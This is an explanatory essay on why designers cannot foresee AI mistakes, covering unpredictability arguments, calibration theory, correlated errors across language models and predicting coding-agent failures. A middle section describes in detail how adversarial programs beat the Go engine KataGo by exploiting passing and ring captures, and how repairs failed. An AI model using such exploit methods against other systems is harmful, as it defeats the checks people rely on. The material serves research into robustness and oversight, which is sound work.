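More training data helps a system find the best rule, but each addition usually helps less than the last. Suppose the doctor with the blood test doesn't know where to put the cut-off, so she places it halfway between the average readings of past patients with each condition. With ten past patients of each kind, her error rate will be about 16.5 per cent on average. With a hundred of each, it will be about 15.9 per cent, and a million more patients will barely lower it. To do much better, she needs a second kind of test or more readings from each patient.

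Extra training text can give a chatbot missing facts as well as patterns. A birthday that appeared once may now appear five times, and one that was missing may now appear. But new text also mentions new people, so the share of facts that appear only once need not fall. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Letting the chatbot search the web helps only with birthdays that someone has published.

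Computing power helps most when the evidence is already available, as with the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It can also reduce the time that careful thought takes. If the person choosing between two options could recall an example in a hundredth of a second instead of a second, her best policy would be to recall seventeen examples, and she would be right 73.7 per cent of the time. Even with unlimited examples, she could never get above 75 per cent, because the better option is right only that often.

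Neither data nor computing power protects a system against a change that its evidence gives no sign of. If the maker of the blood test altered a chemical so that every reading rose by 1, the old cut-off of 1 would give false alarms for half of the patients with the harmless condition. A million records from before the change would only make the doctor more confident in that cut-off.

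## Why designers may be unable to foresee a mistake

The doctor could not have foreseen those false alarms. The designers of a program seem better placed, because they have the program itself, and everything in it comes from their own code or the training they gave it. Since before the first working computer, people have disagreed about whether this lets designers foresee what a program will do.

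### What the programmer puts in

In the 1840s, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She stated that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can do *only* what people know how to order it to do, but Turing observed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Lovelace didn't write "only".

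He also answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, mainly because he hurriedly worked out what to expect, made assumptions and then forgot them. He argued that people tend to assume, wrongly, that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

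Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage. When he gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict the reply to a new number from studying earlier replies. Trying every number at that speed would take more than 500 million years. But Turing had the text of the program, so he could have worked out any single reply by hand, given enough time.

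Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), thought that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but possibly long after it has acted (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also described real checkers programs that adjusted their play by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with quite unforeseen tactics.

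Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied in *Science* four months later. In the abridged passage in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that unless a machine malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel doesn't seem to have softened, since in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* he praised a different paper by Wiener as level-headed but mentioned Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

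Samuel's own program is nevertheless a good example of Wiener's point. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that the program needed only eight or ten hours of play to become better than Samuel. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but he didn't know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a move. The program settled the weights by playing. As Samuel said, he had put in everything that produced them, but he could not have written them down beforehand. Both men's claims can be true, because Samuel's is about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener's is about what the programmer knows in time to act on it.

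### Predicting something smarter

A stronger claim is that designers *cannot* know what a sufficiently capable system will do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the system. That contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

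Before the proof existed, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had described the same idea as a difficulty of his trade, because a writer cannot work out what a character more intelligent than himself would think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, added in 2008 that the outcome may be easy to predict even when the actions are not, which makes this kind of unpredictability different from the noise of a random number generator. An amateur playing a strong chess engine can be nearly certain that it will win, even though she cannot predict its moves, since if she could, she would play as well as it does. On this view, designers of a system smarter than themselves have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do, a consequence known as *Vinge's Principle*.

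The proof rules out only predicting *every* decision, so it doesn't exclude someone foreseeing 999 in every 1,000. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The proof also relies on a doubtful step, that anyone who can predict the system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A designer could run a copy of the system in advance and read off its decision without being as smart as it is.

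More importantly, the proof is about actions in general, and a mistake is a special kind of action. To foresee a mistake, an observer only has to do better than the system in that one case, and can be worse at everything else. For example, someone with no talent for mathematics can predict that a brilliant mathematician will misspell "separate" if he always does.

Yudkowsky points out that we can predict that a strong chess engine will win without being able to predict its moves, but this doesn't help much with foreseeing mistakes. If the engine wins 99 games in 100, someone who predicts a win every time will be wrong only about the game it fails to win.

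Superior ability takes away the easiest way to spot an error, which is to know the right answer already. If a system were right on every question that a person could get right, she could never spot its errors from her own knowledge of the subject. But a system can be far better than every human on average and still get wrong some questions that a beginner gets right. There is a well-documented case of this in the board game Go.

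### How a superhuman Go program lost

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. When both players pass, the game ends and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo, a Go program David Wu published in 2019, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better when the search visits more positions before each move. With about 4,000 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best human players.

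Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved, and it learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights.

Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured a small corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the stray stones kept the large area from earning any points.

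The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 36 games out of 50 when KataGo made ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring.

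Both attackers played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would have beaten easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

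So weaker players can find and exploit a stronger player's errors, and once they know the weakness they can make case-level predictions. The expert could have said before a game how KataGo would lose. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in three years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. It stayed hidden because nobody had steered a game into such a position and noticed what happened, not because the designers lacked skill at Go. Any amateur can see that the ring is in danger. The program that found the weakness needed 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

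The repairs went badly. From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but further training against the repaired KataGo let it win again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair as it progressed, along with two others. One put a defender and an attacker through nine rounds of training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which Wu suspected of evaluating groups of stones too locally, with a vision transformer. The table shows how often a ring attacker won after training against each version.

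| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

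The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but each repaired version had learned to resist only the rings it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues also found a new way to beat the December 2023 version without a ring. That version would give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. With 512 visits, it lost 91 per cent of its games this way.

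The repairs did make attacks harder and increased the computing power they required. One new attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. They also suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

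### Correcting the errors one can see

Wu responded to the ring attack by trying to remove the error, as most developers would. This suggests another reason why mistakes surprise designers. If they correct every error they can foresee, only errors they could not foresee remain in the finished system.

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. Its designers notice that 60 of the errors are among the 100 images taken at night. They can reverse its answers on night-time images, so that the 60 wrong answers become right and the 40 right ones become wrong. With the 40 daytime errors, the total falls to 80 errors. They can do the same for any other group in which the system is wrong more than half the time, until they can't find any more such groups.

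The remaining errors still have a pattern. The system gets 40 of 100 night images wrong and 40 of 900 day images, so errors are nine times as common at night. The designers can't remove these errors by reversing answers, but they can have the system state 60 per cent confidence at night and about 96 per cent by day. If they have only the time of day to use, they then can't predict its errors any better than they could from its stated confidence.

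Before the repair, the system might have claimed 90 per cent confidence in every answer. It would have been calibrated overall, since it was right 900 times in 1,000, but its confidence would have been far too high at night and slightly too low by day. *Multicalibration* is stricter because it requires the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies within every group that a chosen collection of tests can pick out, as well as overall.

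The multicalibration error measures how far a system falls short. Each test *c* in the collection gives every case a weight between −1 and 1. If *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't, the error is the largest absolute value, over all tests, of the average of (*y* − *p*) × *c* across all cases. A test with weight 1 at night and 0 by day gives 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.9), or −0.05, so the error of the unrepaired system is at least 0.05.

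Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) connect this to foreseeing errors in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*. They score each prediction by its *loss*, for example the squared difference between *p* and *y*. With 90 per cent confidence, the loss is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The system estimates its loss as 0.09 on every image, which would be the average if its stated confidence were accurate. An observer who can tell night from day would correctly estimate an average loss of 0.49 for night-time images and 0.046 for the rest.

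They prove that loss estimates better than the system's own can be converted into a test that exposes a multicalibration error, and vice versa. An observer's *advantage* is the amount by which the average squared error of her loss estimates is smaller than that of the system's. If she has an advantage of α, the difference between her estimates and the system's yields a test that exposes a multicalibration error of at least α/2. Conversely, a test of the right form that exposes an error of β yields loss estimates with an advantage of at least β². Earlier research had shown how to use any such test to improve the system's probabilities, so an observer who has an advantage also has the means to improve the system.

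The theorem cannot be used to detect poor calibration in a system that always states a probability of 50 per cent. The system's loss is 0.25 whether it is right or wrong, so no observer can estimate the loss better than the system can.

Gollakota and colleagues also tested the connection on two public datasets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing. They trained several kinds of model on each, then trained second programs to estimate the models' losses. The second programs had the largest advantage over the models that were worst calibrated within subgroups, such as people with a particular occupation or level of education, and almost none over the well-calibrated models. The theorem predicts this, so the experiment mainly shows that the effect is large enough to detect with ordinary methods. The models were small and worked on tables of data, so the results don't show how close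 a chatbot comes to being well calibrated within subgroups.

### When knowing about an error doesn't help

Reversing a wrong answer corrects the mistake only when there are two possible answers. If developers know a chatbot has given the wrong birthday, 364 other dates remain. They can have it abstain, but the user still lacks a date. The theorem doesn't guarantee that errors can be fixed either, since correcting the night-time confidence from 90 to 60 per cent leaves the wrong answers unchanged.

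KataGo's developer knew what kind of position to worry about and had thousands of examples, but the ring attacks still worked. Anyone can also use a system's own code to build a question that the system will get wrong, and no patch can put an end to such questions. Other errors remain because fixing them would be more trouble than leaving them, as when a manual warns about a bug that nobody has fixed. Finished systems therefore contain both foreseen and unforeseen errors, and the unforeseen ones are more likely to cause an accident because nobody has warned the users.

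Whether a mistake can be foreseen also depends on who is trying to foresee it. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model trained on X-rays from many hospitals. A hospital that uses the model may have patients' medical histories, which the model's makers never had, and may see that the model often fails on patients who have had a certain operation.

This argument explains why the remaining mistakes tend to surprise the designers, who have already corrected for the patterns they could see. It doesn't show that those mistakes are unpredictable, since the staff who use the system every day may know when to distrust it.

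### When there is no shortcut

Designers may also be unable to foresee a mistake because, as Wiener remarked, understanding a machine may take as long as running it. Some calculations have a shortcut. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion takes a billion steps, but Gauss's method gives the total in one multiplication. For other programs, nobody knows a faster way to find out what they do than to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*. Yampolskiy cites it as a limit on predicting AI, together with a theorem that the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

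Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs do, such as "prints the word Sydney for some input", and not about properties of their text, such as how long they are. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof for the Sydney example takes the halting theorem as its starting point:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "Sydney".
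2. Take any program and an input for it. Write a new program that runs the old one on that input without printing anything, and then prints "Sydney".
3. The new program prints "Sydney" if the old one halts, and prints nothing if it doesn't.
4. So the checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether the old one halts. No checker can always do that, so the Sydney checker can't exist.

The same method of proof works for "gives a wrong answer to some sum". The theorem therefore rules out a single method for foreseeing such errors in all programs, but designers usually want to know about one program. For one fixed program, the answer to "does it ever print Sydney?" is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is right about it. The theorem leaves open whether the designers can find out which. Sometimes this is easy. For example, the table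 for Turing's four-state machine shows that it prints only 0 and 1.

Even when a program is fixed, there can be questions about it that no method always answers, if its inputs can be any length and it may run forever. One example is a program that runs whatever program it receives as input. But a chatbot with a limit on the length of questions and replies always finishes, so its designers can find out what it will reply to a question by asking it. If it makes random choices, they also have to fix those choices in advance, or the next reply may be different.

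Designers can foresee a system's output by running it first, and those who can do this don't need a shortcut. But they can't try every possible question, and they don't know which ones users will ask. A system that acts in the world also receives inputs that depend on the world. Turing pointed out that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He contrasted this with computers, whose future states anyone can predict from the present state and the inputs. But if a computer controls a rescue helicopter, its inputs depend on the avalanche, so its designers may be unable to foresee them.

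Even a shortcut that perfectly predicts a system's output may not reveal a mistake, because foreseeing an error also requires independent evidence of the right answer. A weather office can run its program tonight and get the exact forecast for tomorrow's rain, but it has to wait until tomorrow to learn whether the forecast was wrong.

There may be a shortcut for predicting a system's overall behaviour even when there is none for predicting its details. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, simple models in which each cell of a grid changes according to the state of its neighbours. As Yampolskiy reports, they found that some of these are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can predict the individual cells without running the whole process. A system's failure rate is also a large-scale property, so its designers may be able to forecast it,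 though they can only find out how accurately by measuring it.

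## Do different systems make different mistakes?

Two systems that are each wrong a fifth of the time could fail on exactly the same cases or have no failures in common. If every system's mistakes were unique to it, neither long experience of human error nor experience with other machines would help much in foreseeing a new machine's errors.

### Weird mistakes

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI's mistakes differ from people's in how weird they are, rather than in their number or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about the subject. According to the essay, language models' errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics, and models express as much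 confidence in absurdly wrong answers as in right ones. A company that uses a model to plan a product therefore has to be sure that it won't make mistakes about things as basic as what money is.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge some similarities between human and AI mistakes. A slight rewording can completely change a model's answer, but pollsters know that wording affects people's answers too. Models also tend to guess familiar place names when the right answer is an exotic one, which may resemble the human habit of choosing whatever comes to mind first.

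### Correcting for coincidence

Two systems can fail on some of the same questions by chance, so researchers have to allow for this when they compare errors. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will also miss about a fifth of the 20 questions the first model missed, so they will share about 4 errors. If they share 12, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce an overlap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

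Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turn this comparison into a score called *error consistency*. It starts from the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong. With 12 shared errors, they are both wrong on 12 questions and both right on 72, which gives 0.84. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of the questions, or 0.68. The score is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

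κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the models' mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. Without the correction for chance, two unrelated models that were each right 99 per cent of the time would match on 98 per cent of questions and look almost identical.

Geirhos and colleagues used the score to compare people with 16 image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, pairs of people scored 0.331 on average. A standard network called ResNet-50 scored only 0.068 with people, but 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. So the networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but different ones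 from people.

The gap also appears in later work on vision. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a follow-up experiment and found margins of error too wide to rank the individual networks, but people's errors still matched each other's better than any network's did. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), people and models took six chart-reading tests, and the models' error patterns matched people's far less closely than people's matched each other's.

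*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four vision models on images generated to target each one. The models agreed with people about half the time, which is chance level, even on images that every participant classified the same way. The generated images are a worst case, so the same rate may not apply to ordinary photographs.

### Questions that mislead people and models alike

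Language models resemble people more closely. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave eight models 160 short puzzles and divided the same puzzles among 120 people. Each puzzle has the beginning and end of a story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, and the right answer is the phone.

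People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the puzzles that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 per cent of the time on those it got wrong, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Across all eight models, the share of models that solved a puzzle had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Some of this overlap may come from the puzzles themselves, because an official answer that most people and most models reject may be debatable.

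Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, studied 142 people and 46 models and found a similar overlap in their mistakes about everyday cause and effect. Both groups do well when soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, but when the soup is on the table instead, both often answer that it gets warmer. People who retook the questions they had failed tended to make the same errors, so inattention is not the main cause.

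A small model, Gemma-4-12b, best matched the human pattern of errors. It got 61 per cent of the questions right, compared with 71 per cent for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent but matched people less well. The weaker match is partly unavoidable, because a model that correctly answers questions most people get wrong can't have the human pattern of errors. This doesn't conflict with Arthur's finding about DeepSeek-R1, since the few mistakes a strong model still makes may be ones that many people make too.

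These findings are hard to reconcile with random errors, which would not help predict how people do on the same puzzles. The essay's claim that errors don't cluster by topic has better support. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reasoned that questions needing the same knowledge should be right or wrong together, and looked for such groups in the answers of 24 models. After allowing for overall skill, the strongest pattern was one very small model's preference for certain answer letters, and hardly any other pattern remained. Models do have gaps in their knowledge, since they invent birthdays mostly for people whom their training text rarely mentions, but those gaps may not follow the subject headings that people use.

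Parts of the essay's description of confidence have dated more than others. Some models do decline questions, and Claude 3 Haiku declined three-quarters of those in SimpleQA. In others, information about errors doesn't reach the user. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) studied two small models that answer questions about photographs. One stated the same confidence every time, and the other usually failed to state any. Yet the probabilities the models computed while answering separated right answers from wrong ones very well. In the best case, the wrong answer had the lower probability in 99 of 100 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On severely underexposed photographs, however, accuracy collapsed and the probabilities did not reveal the errors.

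None of this rules out the weird mistakes that Schneier and Sanders have in mind. Arthur's puzzles offer two plausible answers, so a model can't respond to one by claiming that cabbages eat goats. Tests like these measure how models and people choose between tempting answers, and would miss a rare absurd claim in a long conversation.

### A hundred copies of one model

Two copies of one design, trained on the same data, can fail very differently, even though they ought to be the systems most likely to fail together. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the part of the model that gives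 the final answer.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the usual test. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. The copies' accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used grammar, while the others relied on something close to checking whether the two sentences contained the same words. As with the quick child and the sums, both rules fitted the easy examples, so those examples couldn't show which rule was right.

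D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A learning task is *underspecified* when several rules fit the training data and pass the test equally well. Chance then determines which rule the system learns, and developers can't tell which one from the test score. The remedy is to add information that favours the intended rule, such as training examples with subjects and objects swapped.

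Later work found that copies of a model can differ less in quality than their scores on ordinary test questions suggest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports training a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test questions. Most of the apparent differences in quality therefore came from chance in which test questions each copy missed. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some of its copies really were worse than others.

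Researchers have also repeated the first and much longer stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 such runs across five model sizes and found that they mostly developed alike, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of copies that differ only in random seed grow alike early in training, then drift apart, and later slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Agreement was weakest on rare words and on words that carry content. The study measured predictions rather than mistakes, but its results suggest that copies will differ most about obscure names and facts.

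All this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's chatbots, which cost too much to train 50 times. A company usually trains one model and serves it to everybody, so all its users encounter the same flaws. Even so, the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

### The same wrong answer from rival companies

Different language models often make the same mistakes, although models from different companies might be expected to have less in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For every pair of models, it considered only the questions that both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the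 time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

On the larger leaderboard, two models' agreement was about 7 points higher if they had the same developer, and about 8 points higher if they had the same architecture (the basic plan of the network). More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the developer. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

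Error consistency would miss much of this, because it counts two different wrong answers to a question as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a replacement called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, works out how often the two would pick the same one, and then corrects for chance in the same way as before. Take the two models with 20 errors each and 12 in common, and suppose that every question has four options and that each model is certain of its choice. Unrelated models would now agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 of the questions, or 0.653. The scores depend on how many of the 12 shared errors are the same wrong answer:

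| Same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores with each other, meaning their mistakes overlapped more.

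Newer models show the same trend in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had models judge which of two answers is better. Among the most capable models, the errors of judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between these models and weaker ones that anyone can download was only 0.07. Errors also overlap beyond the strongest models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

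*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Correlations between forecasting errors overstate how far models share flaws, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Unlikely events can't explain the whole gap between models and humans, though, since they affect human forecasters too.

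Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures, because some model is likely to guess right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) put 79 graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models. At least one model got each question right when there were options to choose from, but without the options there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. In a separate test, Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and there were 17 that no model solved. If the models' errors were unrelated, all 67 would miss the same problem only about once in 10²⁰ problems, even if each model were wrong half the time. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, because the automatic grader, which Chen had already corrected once, can still penalise wordy answers.

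### Why the errors overlap

The simplest explanation is that developers train their models on much the same text. A misconception that is common on the web will appear often in the training data of every model trained on web text. This would also explain why language models' errors look more human than those of image networks, since people wrote the text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is consistent with this. It traces models' human-like cognitive biases mainly to the first stage of training and finds that later training changes them less.

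Developers also train models on other models' answers, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. A model trained this way will pick up some of the other model's mistakes along with its knowledge. None of these comparisons measures how much of the overlap comes from such training. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but a model can also learn from the output of another developer's model.

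Sharing an architecture seems to explain only part of the overlap in systems' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that it adds to the overlap, but that the overlap is large even between models with different architectures. Among the image networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared, the two with the most similar mistakes came from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Goel and colleagues studied language models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They found a stronger trend toward similar errors in models trained further to follow instructions, so similarities in this later training may contribute.

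Some of the overlap may come from the tests. A trick question has one tempting wrong answer, and a good model may be more likely than a bad one to choose it, because a bad one answers at random. Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions out of 100. Good models will all answer those two correctly and be marked wrong. The two questions make up a tenth of the errors recorded for a model with 20, but two-fifths for a model with only 5. So accurate models would appear to share more errors even if their real errors were unrelated.

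Both effects seem too small to account for the results. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities and checked the answer key. About 5.5 per cent of the key's answers looked doubtful, and removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5 per cent. The same experiment found no clear difference between models of one family and models of different families, whereas Kim and colleagues found one. Nobody has yet trained large models that differ in only one of these respects, so we can only guess how much each cause contributes.

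### How far a mistake belongs to one system

The estimation experiment also shows that the exact error on one attempt may be unique, but different models usually share the tendency behind it. When one model answered the same question several times, its answers scattered around their average, and the deviation of one attempt was unrelated to that of another. But the averages of different models were off in the same direction, with a correlation between 0.60 and 0.69 after corrections for extreme values and for the size of the quantities.

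Systems that share tendencies still make different mistakes. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions. The hundred copies of BERT were nearly indistinguishable until someone swapped the subjects and objects, so systems' mistakes can differ most where nobody has tested.

A system's full list of mistakes is therefore unique to it, but most of the mistakes on the list are shared with other systems. This overlap makes one model's record useful for predicting another's errors, but it also makes a second model less useful for catching the first model's errors. In the example with 100 questions, the second model has a 60 per cent chance of failing on a question if the first model failed on it, and a 10 per cent chance if the first succeeded. Without knowing the first model's results, the best estimate for every question is 20 per cent.

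## How well failures can be predicted in practice

How much one model's record helps predict another model's failures depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a manager gives an AI agent 100 software bugs to fix. She may want to know how many fixes will fail (the failure rate), which bugs are hard enough that the agent will probably fail on them, or whether the agent's current attempt is going wrong, even though it might fix the same bug on another try.

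The failure rate is the easiest of these to learn. If the new bugs are like the ones the agent has already tried, its past record gives a good estimate, and statisticians can calculate how far off it might be. Case-level prediction includes both identifying hard bugs and identifying bad attempts, and a method can be very good at one but useless for the other.

Researchers often evaluate case-level predictions by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A predictor gives every case a risk score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two attempts failed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two succeeded, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give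 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor whose stated risks were all ten times too low could still get a perfect AUROC.

### Hard bugs and bad attempts

Software agents can work on a bug for a long time before they fail, so several research groups have built programs that watch an agent and raise an alarm when the attempt seems to be going badly. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested whether such programs detect anything about the attempt itself. They used records from seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each of which had tried all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real problems from software projects. Of the 3,492 attempts with known results, 994 failed.

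Shi and Assunção trained predictors to estimate an agent's risk of failure from what it had written and done so far, for instance after 20 steps. Most were simple statistical models based on word frequencies, and a few were small language models. For comparison, they scored each issue's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that had failed on it. This score, which used no information from the attempt, reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for the predictors that used the attempt.

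Combining the two kinds of evidence didn't help. Once Shi and Assunção knew an issue's difficulty and which model was working on it, adding a typical predictor's score changed the AUROC by −0.001. For all 18 versions of the predictors they tried, the change was within the 0.02 margin they had decided in advance to treat as zero.

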